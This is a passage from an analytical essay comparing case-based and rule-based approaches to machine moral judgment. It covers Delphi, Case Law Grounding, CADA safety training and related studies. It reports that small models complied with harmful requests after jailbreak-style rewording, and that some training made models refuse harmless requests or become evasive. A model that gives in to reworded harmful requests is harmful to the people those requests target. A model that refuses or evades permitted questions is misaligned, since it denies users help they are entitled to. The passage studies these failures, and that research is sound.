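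A language model, GPT-3.5, did much better, getting 30 of the 48 posts right when it used guidelines and 42 when it used cases. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that it may have seen posts from the forum in its training, which would raise its scores under both conditions. That makes its overall accuracy hard to interpret, but it does not obviously explain why the model did better with cases.

Five workers judged each post. Those who used old cases agreed on the verdict slightly more often than chance would produce, while those who used guidelines agreed slightly less often than chance. But even the workers who used old cases agreed no better than chance on which cases counted as precedents. This is a little like the National Commission, whose members agreed on verdicts but not on reasons, though the workers' agreement on verdicts was slight.

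For the 2025 version, Chen and Zhang recruited 95 people to predict the decisions of five groups. Three groups were Reddit forums whose moderators had kept or removed comments. The other two were people who had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, split by whether they had been targets of toxic posts. Each participant judged ten cases, using either written rules or 15 retrieved cases. GPT-4 Turbo, a later language model, did the same task. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points.

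| Group whose decisions counted as correct | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large for both people and the model, but the samples are small, and the r/Coronavirus result for people rests on a single batch of ten comments. Matching a moderator's decisions is also a different task from judging right and wrong, even on r/AmItheAsshole, where the question this time was whether to delete a comment. The experiment does show that stored decisions can convey a group's unwritten standards better than its written rules do.

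Participants who had marked their precedents also gave their own opinion on each case, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups with significant gains, these opinions were no more accurate than the verdicts of people who had only the rules. So reading similar cases did not by itself teach people the group's standards, and the gains came from letting the precedents make the final decision, which Toulmin's commissioners made themselves. The r/AmItheAsshole group was again the exception, since people's own opinions there were 20 points more accurate than the rules-only verdicts.

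Case Law Grounding also has no way to leave a case open. If the marked precedents are evenly split, the program adopts the verdict of the nearest one. If a person marks all 15 retrieved cases as not applicable, the program counts this as a tie at zero votes and again adopts the verdict of the nearest case. This is practical for moderating comments, since somebody has to keep or delete each one. In a moral library, however, a person could reject every available comparison and still receive a verdict. The program could easily be changed to abstain by sending cases with no applicable precedents back to people.

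The language model's instructions were vaguer than the people's. They defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment had some similarities to the old one. This left the model to determine which similarities matter, which a casuist would regard as most of the work of comparing cases.

### Extracting the parts of a case automatically

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) brings back the structure that Truth-Teller needed, but uses language models to do the encoding. The tool is meant for professional ethics committees and currently handles engineering cases. Language models read a case and extract nine types of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. Formal vocabularies with precise definitions limit what the models may put under each heading. The tool then looks for similar past cases and records where each piece of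 information came from.

Engineering suits this method unusually well because it already has a library of decided cases. The Board of Ethical Review at the US National Society of Professional Engineers has interpreted the society's code of ethics since 1954 and has issued more than 650 opinions. Extracting the factors in each case automatically could make such a library much easier to use, but a model that overlooks a promise in the text removes that factor from every later comparison. Engineers also have a code that specifies which obligations to look for, whereas people who disagree about moral theory may disagree about whether something is an obligation at all.

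### Easy cases settle little

The harder a precedent was to decide, the more cases it settles. Under the a fortiori constraint, the number doubles for each factor on the winning side that the precedent lacked, and doubles again for each factor on the losing side that it contained. The panel's first case lacked p3 and contained c1, so it settles four cases. If the client's reliance alone had outweighed all three factors for silence, the decision would have settled 32 cases, half of the total. A case with all three factors for telling and none for silence settles only itself.

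This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build on agreed verdicts, because people with different theories agree most readily when nearly all the considerations point the same way. The Tuskegee study is such a case, and under the constraint we could use it to condemn only studies with at least as much against them and no more in their favor.

Anna, Ben and Carla, the three judges of the game company, have the same problem, since neither of the two verdicts they share settles any of the other six cases. The constraint still helps, because adding a feature that counts against a sale can't turn a wrong sale into a fine one. This reduces the rules that fit the two verdicts from 64 to 18, but those 18 still include the judges' own three rules and the two-feature rule.

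Judging more cases only slowly reduces the number that the constraint leaves open. Suppose the panel on professionals counts factors and requires telling unless more of them favor silence. Its members would have to judge 35 of the 64 cases before the constraint settled the other 29. With ten factors on each side there are about a million possible cases, and a precedent with five factors on each side settles 1,024 of them, or a tenth of one percent. Real cases don't spread evenly over the possibilities, so a few well-chosen precedents might cover a good share of everyday questions. Even so, a program that applied only the constraint would probably return most unfamiliar cases to people. A program that answers every case, as Case Law Grounding does, has to base many of its verdicts on a sense of similarity that was not part of what people agreed on.

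## Training models on judged cases

Delphi's developers used the verdicts in the Norm Bank to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The finished model answers from the weights alone, without looking up old cases. It therefore answers every case, including the many that the a fortiori constraint would leave open, but it cites no precedent that anyone could check or dispute.

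### How verdicts get into the weights

The developers started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, trained on web text. They used a version called UNICORN, which had extra training on questions about everyday common sense. Moral verdicts often depend on such knowledge. For example, people can't judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin unless they know what a live wire does.

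The developers then trained UNICORN on about 1.4 million of the Norm Bank's entries and held back the rest. The training program takes 16 entries at a time. Suppose one of them is "running the blender at 5am", with the answer "it's rude". For each weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the model more likely to produce that answer, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Delphi's training took 400,000 of these rounds, or about three days.

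Delphi uses the same weights for every query, so training it on a verdict about a blender also slightly changes its answers about lawnmowers and drum kits. This lets it extend verdicts to cases nobody has judged, but also makes it hard to tell which training entries produced a given answer. To be sure of removing a bad entry's influence, the developers would have to delete the entry and retrain the model.

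For each situation, Delphi outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The model also computes a probability for each class, so its developers could make it abstain when no class has a high enough probability. That would only work if the highest probability were lower on cases that people disagree about.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with general language models from OpenAI on held-out questions from the Norm Bank. The general models had no training on the Norm Bank, but in some tests the prompt for GPT-3 included a few sample questions and answers.

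| Model | Sample answers shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | none | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% |

According to the detailed results in *Can machines learn morality?*, Delphi's 92.8 percent is the average of two human ratings, 91.2 percent for its judgments of situations and 94.3 percent for its answers to yes-or-no statements. Three online workers voted on whether each answer was plausible. This is a looser standard than giving the same answer as the worker who originally judged the case, since two different answers can both be plausible.

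In an automatic test against the recorded classes, Delphi chose correctly among good, discretionary and bad 80.4 percent of the time. The figure rose to 93.5 percent when the developers counted good and discretionary as one class, so about two thirds of the errors were confusions between those two. The developers consider that boundary blurry, and for many everyday actions it is. But it also separates what a person may do from what is good to do, and moral theories disagree about where it lies. A utilitarian and a libertarian might both judge giving half one's income to charity "not bad" but disagree about most other aspects of it.

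GPT-3's 60.2 percent was measured differently, by having the model pick the most probable class without rating any text. It got 52.3 percent right on situations, below the 66.1 percent it would have scored by always choosing the more common class. Thirty sample answers raised its score to 82.8 percent with no change to its weights. Thirty examples can hardly have taught it much about morality, so its earlier score was probably low partly because it lacked information about what kind of answer the test required.

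GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without seeing any sample answers, so its gap to Delphi may have a similar explanation. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a model to predict human moral judgment. Their results support this for this particular crowd's judgments in this format. But GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and general models of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable, so its score is a poor guide to how they would do.

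### How much the judged cases taught

The developers also trained a smaller version of T5 on random fractions of the Norm Bank. With 0.1 percent of the training entries, about 1,400, the model reached 86.9 percent accuracy. With all of them it reached 93.2 percent, so a thousand times as many verdicts only roughly halved the error rate.

The most natural explanation is that the model had already learned most of what it needed from web text, including which acts people describe as rude, kind or cruel. The first thousand or so verdicts may have mainly taught it how to express this knowledge as an answer. If so, the Norm Bank's judges shaped less of Delphi's behavior than one would expect from the figure of 1.7 million. When Delphi judges something unlike anything in the Norm Bank, it probably relies heavily on text that nobody selected for its moral views and that the parties to an agreement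 never accepted.

The model learned more from detailed cases. The developers used a list of linking words, such as "while" and "after", to separate bare actions like "speaking" from situations with some context, like "speaking loudly in a library". A model trained only on the bare actions, about 7 percent of the data, scored 87.1 percent. A model trained on a random 1 percent of the data, which included both kinds, scored 89.7 percent. The word list is crude, but the result fits the casuist's view that much of the moral information in a case lies in its circumstances.

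A further experiment shows how easily developers can retrain such a model on more cases. The full ETHICS benchmark has separate sets of questions about justice, duties, virtues, utility and common-sense morality. The developers trained Delphi, T5 and UNICORN on the same 100 examples from each set. Delphi did best on every set, by varying margins. On utility it scored 84.9 percent against 82.8 for T5, and on duties 49.6 percent against 24.7 for UNICORN.

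Jiang and colleagues present this as evidence that general moral training transfers to different moral frameworks. It also means that a model trained on common verdicts can become somewhat better at either utilitarian or duty-based judgments depending on its last hundred examples, so whoever chooses those examples has a lot of influence for very little work.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Delphi's held-out questions come from the same forums, workers and templates as its training questions. Many entries are about roommates and relatives, so a held-out question about a quarrel probably resembles several training questions. Delphi's 92.8 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges unfamiliar cases.

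Delphi's developers also tested it on 259 situations they wrote themselves, starting with a simple action and adding or changing details. Delphi's answer to "ignoring a phone call from my friend" was "it's rude", but it changed to "it's ok" for a friend "with whom I just had a fight". Mowing the lawn at night became acceptable in Delphi's answers if the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7 percent of the 259 right, while GPT-3 got 75.4 percent with three sample answers and 72.6 percent with thirty.

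These results are impressive because a model that had only memorized verdicts on actions could not have adjusted them like this. But the situations are short phrases about everyday life, much like Norm Bank entries with an extra clause, and Delphi's developers wrote them.

An outside test gave a very different result. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected 148 short stories about breaking a rule, and asked US residents whether each exception was acceptable. The stories involve three rules:

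- Don't cut in line. Of the people asked, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5 percent would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front.
- Don't interfere with other people's property. A stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbor's house, or threatens to kill his son if he refuses.
- Don't cannonball into the pool. This rule belongs to an invented summer camp, which adopted it either to keep splashes off the children's art or to spare them the noise.

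The third rule is a good test of casuistry because nobody can know its exceptions from experience, so people have to ask what the rule is for. In one story, the rule is meant to protect the art, and the child is so small that she makes no noise but still makes a big splash. Only 32 percent of people would let her jump.

Delphi agreed with the majority on 61.3 percent of the stories, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 60.8 percent. On the stories about lines, Delphi did no better than that program. Nearly all of Delphi's errors, 97.7 percent, came from forbidding an exception that most people allowed.

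The comparison is somewhat unfair to Delphi because the stories average 52 words, longer than most of its training entries, and concern only three rules. People were also divided on some of the stories, so the majority's answer is not always an agreed verdict. Still, a person who had learned from a million everyday judgments would surely allow more exceptions than Delphi did. Delphi had evidently learned that cutting in line is wrong but not when it is excusable.

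In the same test, the researchers compared each model's probability that an exception was acceptable with the share of people who accepted it. Delphi's probabilities were off by 42 percentage points on average, and only one of the other language models did worse. If a system used probabilities like these to decide when to abstain, it would often give a confident verdict where people were split.

The researchers had InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. A casuist would ask much the same questions. Answering them raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 64.4 to 66.1 percent, and it allowed exceptions much more often.

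Today's general models would very likely beat these scores, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the stories and answers have been public since 2022. A newer model may have been trained on them, as GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the forum posts in Chen and Zhang's experiment. A fair test of a 2026 model would need new stories, preferably about newly invented rules.

### Adding principles to Delphi

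Jiang and colleagues knew that Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make, and gave "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query that needs explicit reasoning. They built two modified versions of Delphi.

Delphi+ received additional training on queries from the public demonstration, most of them about social identities. The developers tested both models with 8,094 statements that combine a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They treated every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements and Delphi+ with 0.7 percent.

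Delphi-Hybrid adds the ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert and works through a case in steps:

1. Another language model paraphrases the case, and a program splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole case, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. A model of everyday cause and effect lists likely motives and consequences. The system searches these for words connected with Gert's rules, such as the rule against killing, and produces further verdicts from the rules.
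4. The system marks every pair of verdicts that conflict and then looks for the best set to keep. A set earns the weight of each verdict in it, plus one point for every conflicting pair from which it drops at least one verdict.
5. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the case.

Delphi's verdicts on the whole case and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other verdicts have a weight of 1. Suppose the rule against killing yields "bad", while Delphi's verdicts on the case and on one paraphrase are both "discretionary". Keeping all three verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points. Dropping the rule scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, where the 2 is for the two conflicts this resolves, so the system drops the rule. A rule's verdict can be dropped once it conflicts with two others, whereas one of Delphi's main verdicts has to conflict with at least four.

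This version raised accuracy by 3.7 points on a set of morally charged queries from the demonstration and lowered it by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. The developers had picked the demonstration queries because Delphi did poorly on them, so a change had more room to raise accuracy there than to lower it.

People can inspect the list of verdicts behind each answer, which is an improvement on Delphi alone. They can see, for example, that the system condemned an act because of the rule against killing. But the list contains no precedents, only Delphi's opinions on parts of the case and the output of the rules.

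Rawls wanted principles to be able to correct widely shared judgments. But the developers chose the weights that worked best on development data, and they scored the system on its agreement with people's judgments. A principle therefore gets whatever weight best helps the system match those judgments. It can correct Delphi where Delphi departs from what most of the judges think, but it is unlikely to correct a prejudice that most of them share.

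### Rules or cases for a language model

Developers of general models face a similar choice when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason through detailed written safety rules before it answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with short rules accompanied by cases. It likens the detailed rules to statutes and the cases to precedents. Its motivating example is an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that they host themselves. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would refuse, although the request is harmless in that setting.

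They first tested the two approaches without changing the model's weights, by putting either the rules or the cases into its instructions. They used two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Deepthought-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The models received 313 harmful requests, first as written and then reworded by two known methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, so lower is better.

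| Model | Requests | No added instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 8B | as written | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | method A | 44 | 78 | 72 |
| | method B | 19 | 62 | 56 |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | as written | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | method A | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| | method B | 39 | 51 | 39 |
| Deepthought-8B | as written | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| | method A | 84 | 56 | 48 |
| | method B | 49 | 27 | 20 |

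Short rules with cases did better than detailed rules in every row. But against reworded requests, the LLaMA models mostly did best with no added instructions. Having to reason about the request seems to have led them to comply. In one printed example, the smaller LLaMA model refused a question about assassination techniques when it had no instructions. With the detailed rules, it concluded that the question violated none of them and began to answer.

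The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules make a model look for alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

The instructions with cases also had much shorter rules, and no model received the short rules without cases. The results therefore cannot show whether the cases helped or whether small models just follow long instructions poorly.

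### Training on refusals

The researchers then used the cases to train the 8B LLaMA model and Deepthought. They made 500 examples of requests with reasoning and a refusal. One version included detailed rules, and another included short rules and cases. A third version contained refusals without reasoning. The trained models then answered without special instructions.

Training with cases again beat training with detailed rules, though sometimes narrowly. For Deepthought under method A, compliance fell from 84 percent to 80 percent with rules and 79 percent with cases. Training with bare refusals protected better than training with cases in three of the four comparisons with reworded requests, but it also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

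The trained model does not refer to the cases when it reasons. In one training example, which concerns a request for an untraceable poison, the reasoning was written with the help of the cases. It mentions possible harm and the law but does not compare the request with anything else. As with Delphi, the cases influence the answer only through the model's weights.

Jin and colleagues' final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model reads one of 500 harmful requests together with short rules and relevant cases, writes its reasoning, and answers. Its reward is −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from the original model.

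Under method A, the LLaMA model's compliance fell from 44 to 20 percent, and under method B from 19 to 8 percent. Deepthought improved less and still complied with 76 percent of requests under method A. Neither model became noticeably worse at mathematics or general knowledge. On a test of 250 harmless requests, the share that LLaMA answered rose from 88.0 to 89.1 percent (about three more requests), and Deepthought's share rose from 88.8 to 91.2 percent (about six more).

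The study compared CADA only with the original models and with other ways of training on cases. It did not apply the same reinforcement learning to detailed rules, so CADA's own gains may come more from the reward than from the cases. The models are small and date from 2024, and a frontier model from 2026 would probably handle long rules much better. Jin and colleagues add that the boundary between safe and helpful is subjective, and that they cannot guarantee protection against new attacks.

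The verdicts came from BeaverTails, an existing collection of requests, from which the researchers took 15,582 marked unsafe. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sorted these into twelve categories of hazard, based mostly on a list from the industry group MLCommons, and the researchers discarded the roughly 2,500 that fit none. The verdict on every remaining request was to refuse. GPT-4o also graded the reasoning in the examples written with detailed rules, and a smaller related model graded the models' final answers. People supplied the original labels, but AI grading determined much of what counted as a good example or a good result.

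The verdict was also coarse. For simplicity, the researchers had the models answer every request in a hazardous category with a one-sentence refusal, including requests about suicide, where a model might otherwise express sympathy or suggest professional help. Many people who agree that a model should not describe methods of suicide would reject a bare refusal. This sort of problem is why the University of Washington's experts could choose among five types of response.

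A library that contains only refusals also can't teach a model when to help, because under the a fortiori constraint it can require new refusals but never an answer. The models stayed helpful largely because they had already learned to answer harmless requests, and the penalty for drifting preserved this. The verdict on the instructor's website, the kind of case that motivated the study, would therefore depend mainly on how the original model's developer had trained it.

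### Worked cases in developers' own documents

AI companies also publish documents that combine rules with cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates many of its principles with short sample conversations that contrast better replies with worse ones. Its first version, from May 2024, compares two similar cases, as a casuist might. The model should refuse a user who asks how to get away with shoplifting, but it should help a shop owner who asks which methods shoplifters use. The two users request nearly the same information but give different purposes.

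Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions. For everything else, it mostly gives reasons and asks the model to use judgment, using particular hard situations as illustrations.

In both documents the company states its principles first and uses cases to explain them, whereas a casuist starts from the cases. The company's staff also decide the verdicts, though outsiders can read them and object. In the shoplifting pair, anyone who claims to own a shop gets the benefit of the doubt, and a reader who thinks this too trusting can point to the verdict they disagree with. Once a company trains a model on such examples, the reader cannot find the verdict inside the model and can only judge it by its answers about shoplifting.

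## Whether a theory comes in with the generalization

A trained model gives verdicts on cases that nobody has judged. People who agreed only on the judged cases may suspect that these new verdicts bring in a moral theory, which could mean one of three things. The verdicts might all fit some theory. They might favor one party's theory where the parties disagree. Or they might change what people later believe, which depends as much on how people treat a machine's answers as on the answers themselves.

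Showing that a model's verdicts fit some theory means little, because any set of verdicts fits some rule, even if that rule is only a long list of the cases with their answers. The claim becomes interesting when the rule is short enough to state, such as "save as many lives as possible". Favoring one party to an incompletely theorized agreement is more serious, because the model would then be settling the disagreements that the parties had set aside. A model can favor one party without following any short rule.

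### Why more agreed cases do not help

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) discusses Delphi's correct judgment that running over one person to save four is more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they produce, would agree. So would a deontologist, who thinks that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever their results. Both could accept this comparison into a case library. But they would disagree about whether the driver may run over the one person at all, which the utilitarian would allow and the deontologist would forbid.

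Suppose two theories, such as a utilitarian and a deontological one, give the same verdict on every case in the library and opposite verdicts on n other cases, each of which needs a yes or a no. Each answer a system gives to those n cases agrees with one theory and contradicts the other. If the system answers all of them and agrees with the utilitarian theory on k, it agrees with the deontological theory on n − k, so it can agree more often with one only by agreeing less often with the other. With 100 contested cases, a system that gives the utilitarian answer 70 times gives the deontological answer 30 times.

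This holds for a neural network, a program that looks up precedents, or a committee. Adding more agreed verdicts to the library would not rule out either theory, because both already give every agreed verdict. Only a verdict on a contested case could rule one out, and one party would then have to accept a verdict it believes is wrong.

The argument depends on the yes-or-no format. If the system can also answer "it's up to the driver", it can contradict both parties, since the utilitarian thinks the driver must save the four and the deontologist thinks he must not. On other questions, such as whether to eat meat, one side already holds the middle answer.

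The argument also depends on whose theories count. For any case outside the library, someone could invent a rule that fits the library and gives the opposite answer, as with the 64 rules that fit the two shared verdicts on the game company. If every such rule counted, every new case would be contested. So whether a case is contested depends on a list of actual parties, which somebody has to draw up.

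### Abstaining, splitting and compromising

The system could abstain on contested cases and let people decide them, as they would in a long reflection anyway. But it would have trouble recognizing these cases, because a library of agreed verdicts contains no examples of them. The builders could ask each party to judge some further cases separately, train one model for each party, and have the system give a verdict only where the models agree.

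As a rough illustration, suppose there are two parties, and each model predicts its own party's verdict correctly 90 percent of the time, with errors independent of the other model's. Suppose also that the parties disagree on 100 of 1,000 new cases. On these contested cases, the models agree only if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The system would therefore answer 18 contested cases and return 82. It would also return 162 of the 900 cases on which the parties agree, because exactly one model would be wrong on 18 percent of those too. It would give 756 verdicts in total, and in 18 of them it would side with one party without anyone noticing.

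That seems quite good, although about a quarter of the cases would go back to people. But the assumption of independent errors is probably too generous. If both models start from the same pretrained model and it leans towards utilitarian answers, the deontologists' model will make most of the mistakes on contested cases, and most of the 18 verdicts will favor the utilitarians.

Abstaining also leaves things as they are until someone decides. A hospital that gets no verdict on whether to switch off a patient's ventilator will normally keep it running, which suits people who think switching it off would be wrong.

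Researchers at Anthropic produced a model that often abstained, apparently without intending it. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific rules. One language model wrote pairs of answers to questions, and another chose the better answer in each pair according to the principle. The researchers used these choices to train a third model to score answers, and then trained a chatbot with 175 billion weights to earn high scores.

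The researchers asked the chatbot whether it would make various statements about politics, religion and ethics. It answered "no" to nearly all of them, whichever side they took, because it declined to have an opinion. When the statement was about welcoming immigrants, the chatbot replied that people should decide such issues and that AI systems shouldn't express opinions on them, but it also called welcoming immigrants an important human value. So it formally abstained but hinted fairly clearly at a verdict. Another version, which the researchers trained without any data on helpfulness, grew more evasive and less helpful as training went on. An evasive model does abstain on contested cases, but it also abstains on many other questions.

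Instead of abstaining, a system could give each party half of the contested cases. If it assigns them at random, two patients in identical situations may get opposite verdicts, which breaks the casuist's most basic rule. An equal count also means little, because the parties care more about some cases than others, as when a deontologist wins fifty disputes about white lies but loses fifty about killing.

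Splitting by subject is more sensible. Utilitarians might decide how to divide a public health budget, and deontologists what doctors may do to a patient without consent. Many people already think somewhat like this. But the parties would have to negotiate who decides which subjects, and the resulting compromise would cover new cases and so work like a theory.

A compromise rule can also combine the theories on every case. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes this approach, which trains a separate model on each of several ethical theories and aggregates them. But the theories do not measure wrongness in the same units. Suppose a driver could run over one person to save four. A utilitarian model might score this at +3, one point for each life saved on balance. If the deontological model scores killing at −5, the total is −2 and the driver must not do it. If its builders had scored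 killing at −2, the total would be +1 and the driver should go ahead. Deontology offers no way to choose between −5 and −2. Whoever sets the number decides a large class of contested cases, and the result is a view about how much killing matters that neither party held before. The parties might still accept it, as some people accept the 14-day limit on embryo research, but the builders would have to ask them.

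### What Delphi's answers fit

Researchers can test which way existing systems lean on contested cases. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires through its public website, rewording the items as short statements that it could label. They reasoned that a model that generalizes to new situations must have learned some general principles, and they wanted to know which ones.

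The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Impartial beneficence is the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally. Instrumental harm is the belief that people may harm some to achieve a greater good for others. The researchers turned each of the scale's nine statements into an action that a utilitarian would approve and its opposite. They also gave Delphi some stories from earlier psychological studies. In two of them, a runaway streetcar is about to kill five workers. The reader can save them in one story by switching the streetcar to a track where it will kill one man, and in the other by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

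| Test | Delphi's answers |
|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | Agreed with every approved action |
| Instrumental harm | Agreed with none |
| Switching the streetcar to kill one instead of five | "It's ok" |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge to save five | "It's not ok" |
| Eight other stories about sacrificing one person for the rest | Wrong in all eight |
| Five harmless but disgusting acts, such as eating the family's dead dog | Wrong in all five |
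| Sixteen breaches of convention, such as ketchup on a Caesar salad | Wrong in eleven |

Delphi agreed fully with impartial beneficence and not at all with instrumental harm. Many people share this view that everyone matters equally, but nobody may use one person as a means to help others. Utilitarians disagree because they also accept instrumental harm, and some people disagree because they think they owe more to their own family or country than to strangers. So Delphi did favor some parties over others.

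Fraser and colleagues found a similar slant in the other questionnaires. Delphi gave more weight to personal rights and freedoms than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys of people, this pattern is more common among young, educated and liberal Americans, who seem to have made up most of the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank. Earlier research on the Oxford scale found that Democrats were more likely to endorse impartial beneficence and Republicans more likely to endorse instrumental harm.

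Delphi's verdicts leaned towards one group of people, but they did not follow a consistent theory that anyone could use to predict the next verdict. The researchers used the questionnaires to predict its verdicts on the stories, and two of the predictions failed. They expected Delphi to reject switching the streetcar, because it had rejected every other instrumental harm. They also expected it to tolerate the disgusting acts, because people who care mostly about autonomy and harm usually do.

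The exact scores deserve little trust, because these questionnaires were written for people and Delphi's answers changed with the wording. The researchers also reported that Delphi gave firmer answers about acting than about refraining. Its answer was that torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds is wrong, but its answer about not torturing him was only "it's expected", which is in the discretionary class. This could reflect a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, or just a training set made up mostly of things people do.

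### Choosing a theory with 119 cases

Another experiment shows that it takes little to move a model from one theory to another. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each dilemma and choose an action three times: as a utilitarian, as a deontologist, and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what an action shows about a person's character.

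In one dilemma, a soldier meets a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian reasoning led to killing the enemy, and the other two led to sparing him. In another, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim and ignores orders to drop the weapon. All three led to shooting the armed man.

The three theories disagreed on only 171 of the 680 dilemmas, even though human annotators had disagreed on all of them. Perhaps the theories really do agree more often than people do. But a single language model did the reasoning for all three, and its bias toward a particular answer may have affected each verdict. A Kantian and a utilitarian philosopher working separately might have disagreed much more. The explanation matters because the number of contested cases determines how often a system would have to abstain.

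An and Du then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 119 of the contested dilemmas. The model gained 3 points for a choice that matched the target theory, lost 1 for a choice that didn't, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could gain up to 2 more points for using words associated with the theory in its reasoning. An and Du trained one copy for each theory and tested each copy on 50 other contested dilemmas, with a prompt that mentioned no theory.

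| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained towards utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained towards deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training towards virtue ethics never improved on the starting score.

An and Du measure how often the model chose the actions each theory approves, then apply a formula that makes the three results add up to 1 and exaggerates the gaps between them. The scores are therefore not shares of decisions. They also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look better. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse. Still, the utilitarian shift is too large to be just a result of how they scored the models.

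So whoever supplies verdicts on about a hundred contested cases can largely choose which theory the model follows. The starting model already leaned towards virtue ethics, which An and Du tentatively attribute to the text it was pretrained on. A more informative experiment for a case library, which An and Du did not run, would train a model only on the 509 dilemmas where the theories agree and then test which theory it follows on the other 171. If several pretrained models followed different theories after the same training, the theory would be coming from their pretraining.

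### Models that mix theories

General models do not seem to follow one theory throughout. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must say which of two people or groups to save. The people vary in age, sex, fitness, social status and number. Another language model sorted the reasons in each answer into 16 types, eight consequentialist (about results, such as saving more lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally). Each score is the consequentialist share of reasons minus the deontological share, so +1 means purely consequentialist reasons and −1 purely deontological ones.

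Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal, and this contrast was stronger in more capable models. The average also varied by subject. It was +0.36 for choices between young and old and −0.14 for choices between men and women when models reasoned before deciding. Samway and colleagues describe this reasoning as mostly deontological, but its overall average was +0.05, which is about even. The overall average rose to +0.23 when models decided first and explained afterwards.

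A simple rule would produce much the same mixture: save the larger group, and treat people equally when the numbers are equal. The mixture is not strong evidence of neutrality, because that rule is a moral view. Some people reject it and hold, for example, that the one person and the five should have the same chance of rescue.

The sorting is also debatable. It counts "save the vulnerable" as deontological, though a utilitarian might favor it for its results, and it counts saving more lives as consequentialist, though many deontologists would save more lives if they could do so without using anyone as a means. The models also had little chance to abstain. If one refused or answered in the wrong format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in all.

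Training can change a model's balance between moral theories. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after a stage of training on human preferences between answers. Three gave more deontological reasons afterward, and all four became more likely to save the larger group. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning gave more consequentialist reasons than their ordinary counterparts in five of six pairs. Developers use that reasoning training mainly to make models better at tasks like mathematics and programming, so the balance can shift as a side effect.

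Kundu and colleagues make a related point about their single principle, "what's best for humanity." They call it a potentially huge problem that the principle leaves its interpretation to the AI system. They expect that interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presume that the pretraining text determines it in some complicated way. Their method worked adequately only with the largest model they tried, which fits this explanation, since a larger model has learned more from that text. The principle resembles the legislators' "reasonable" in Sunstein's example, except that the details come from web text rather than from officials. A library of cases is far more specific than one principle, but it doesn't cover every new case either.

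### Whether likeness needs a principle

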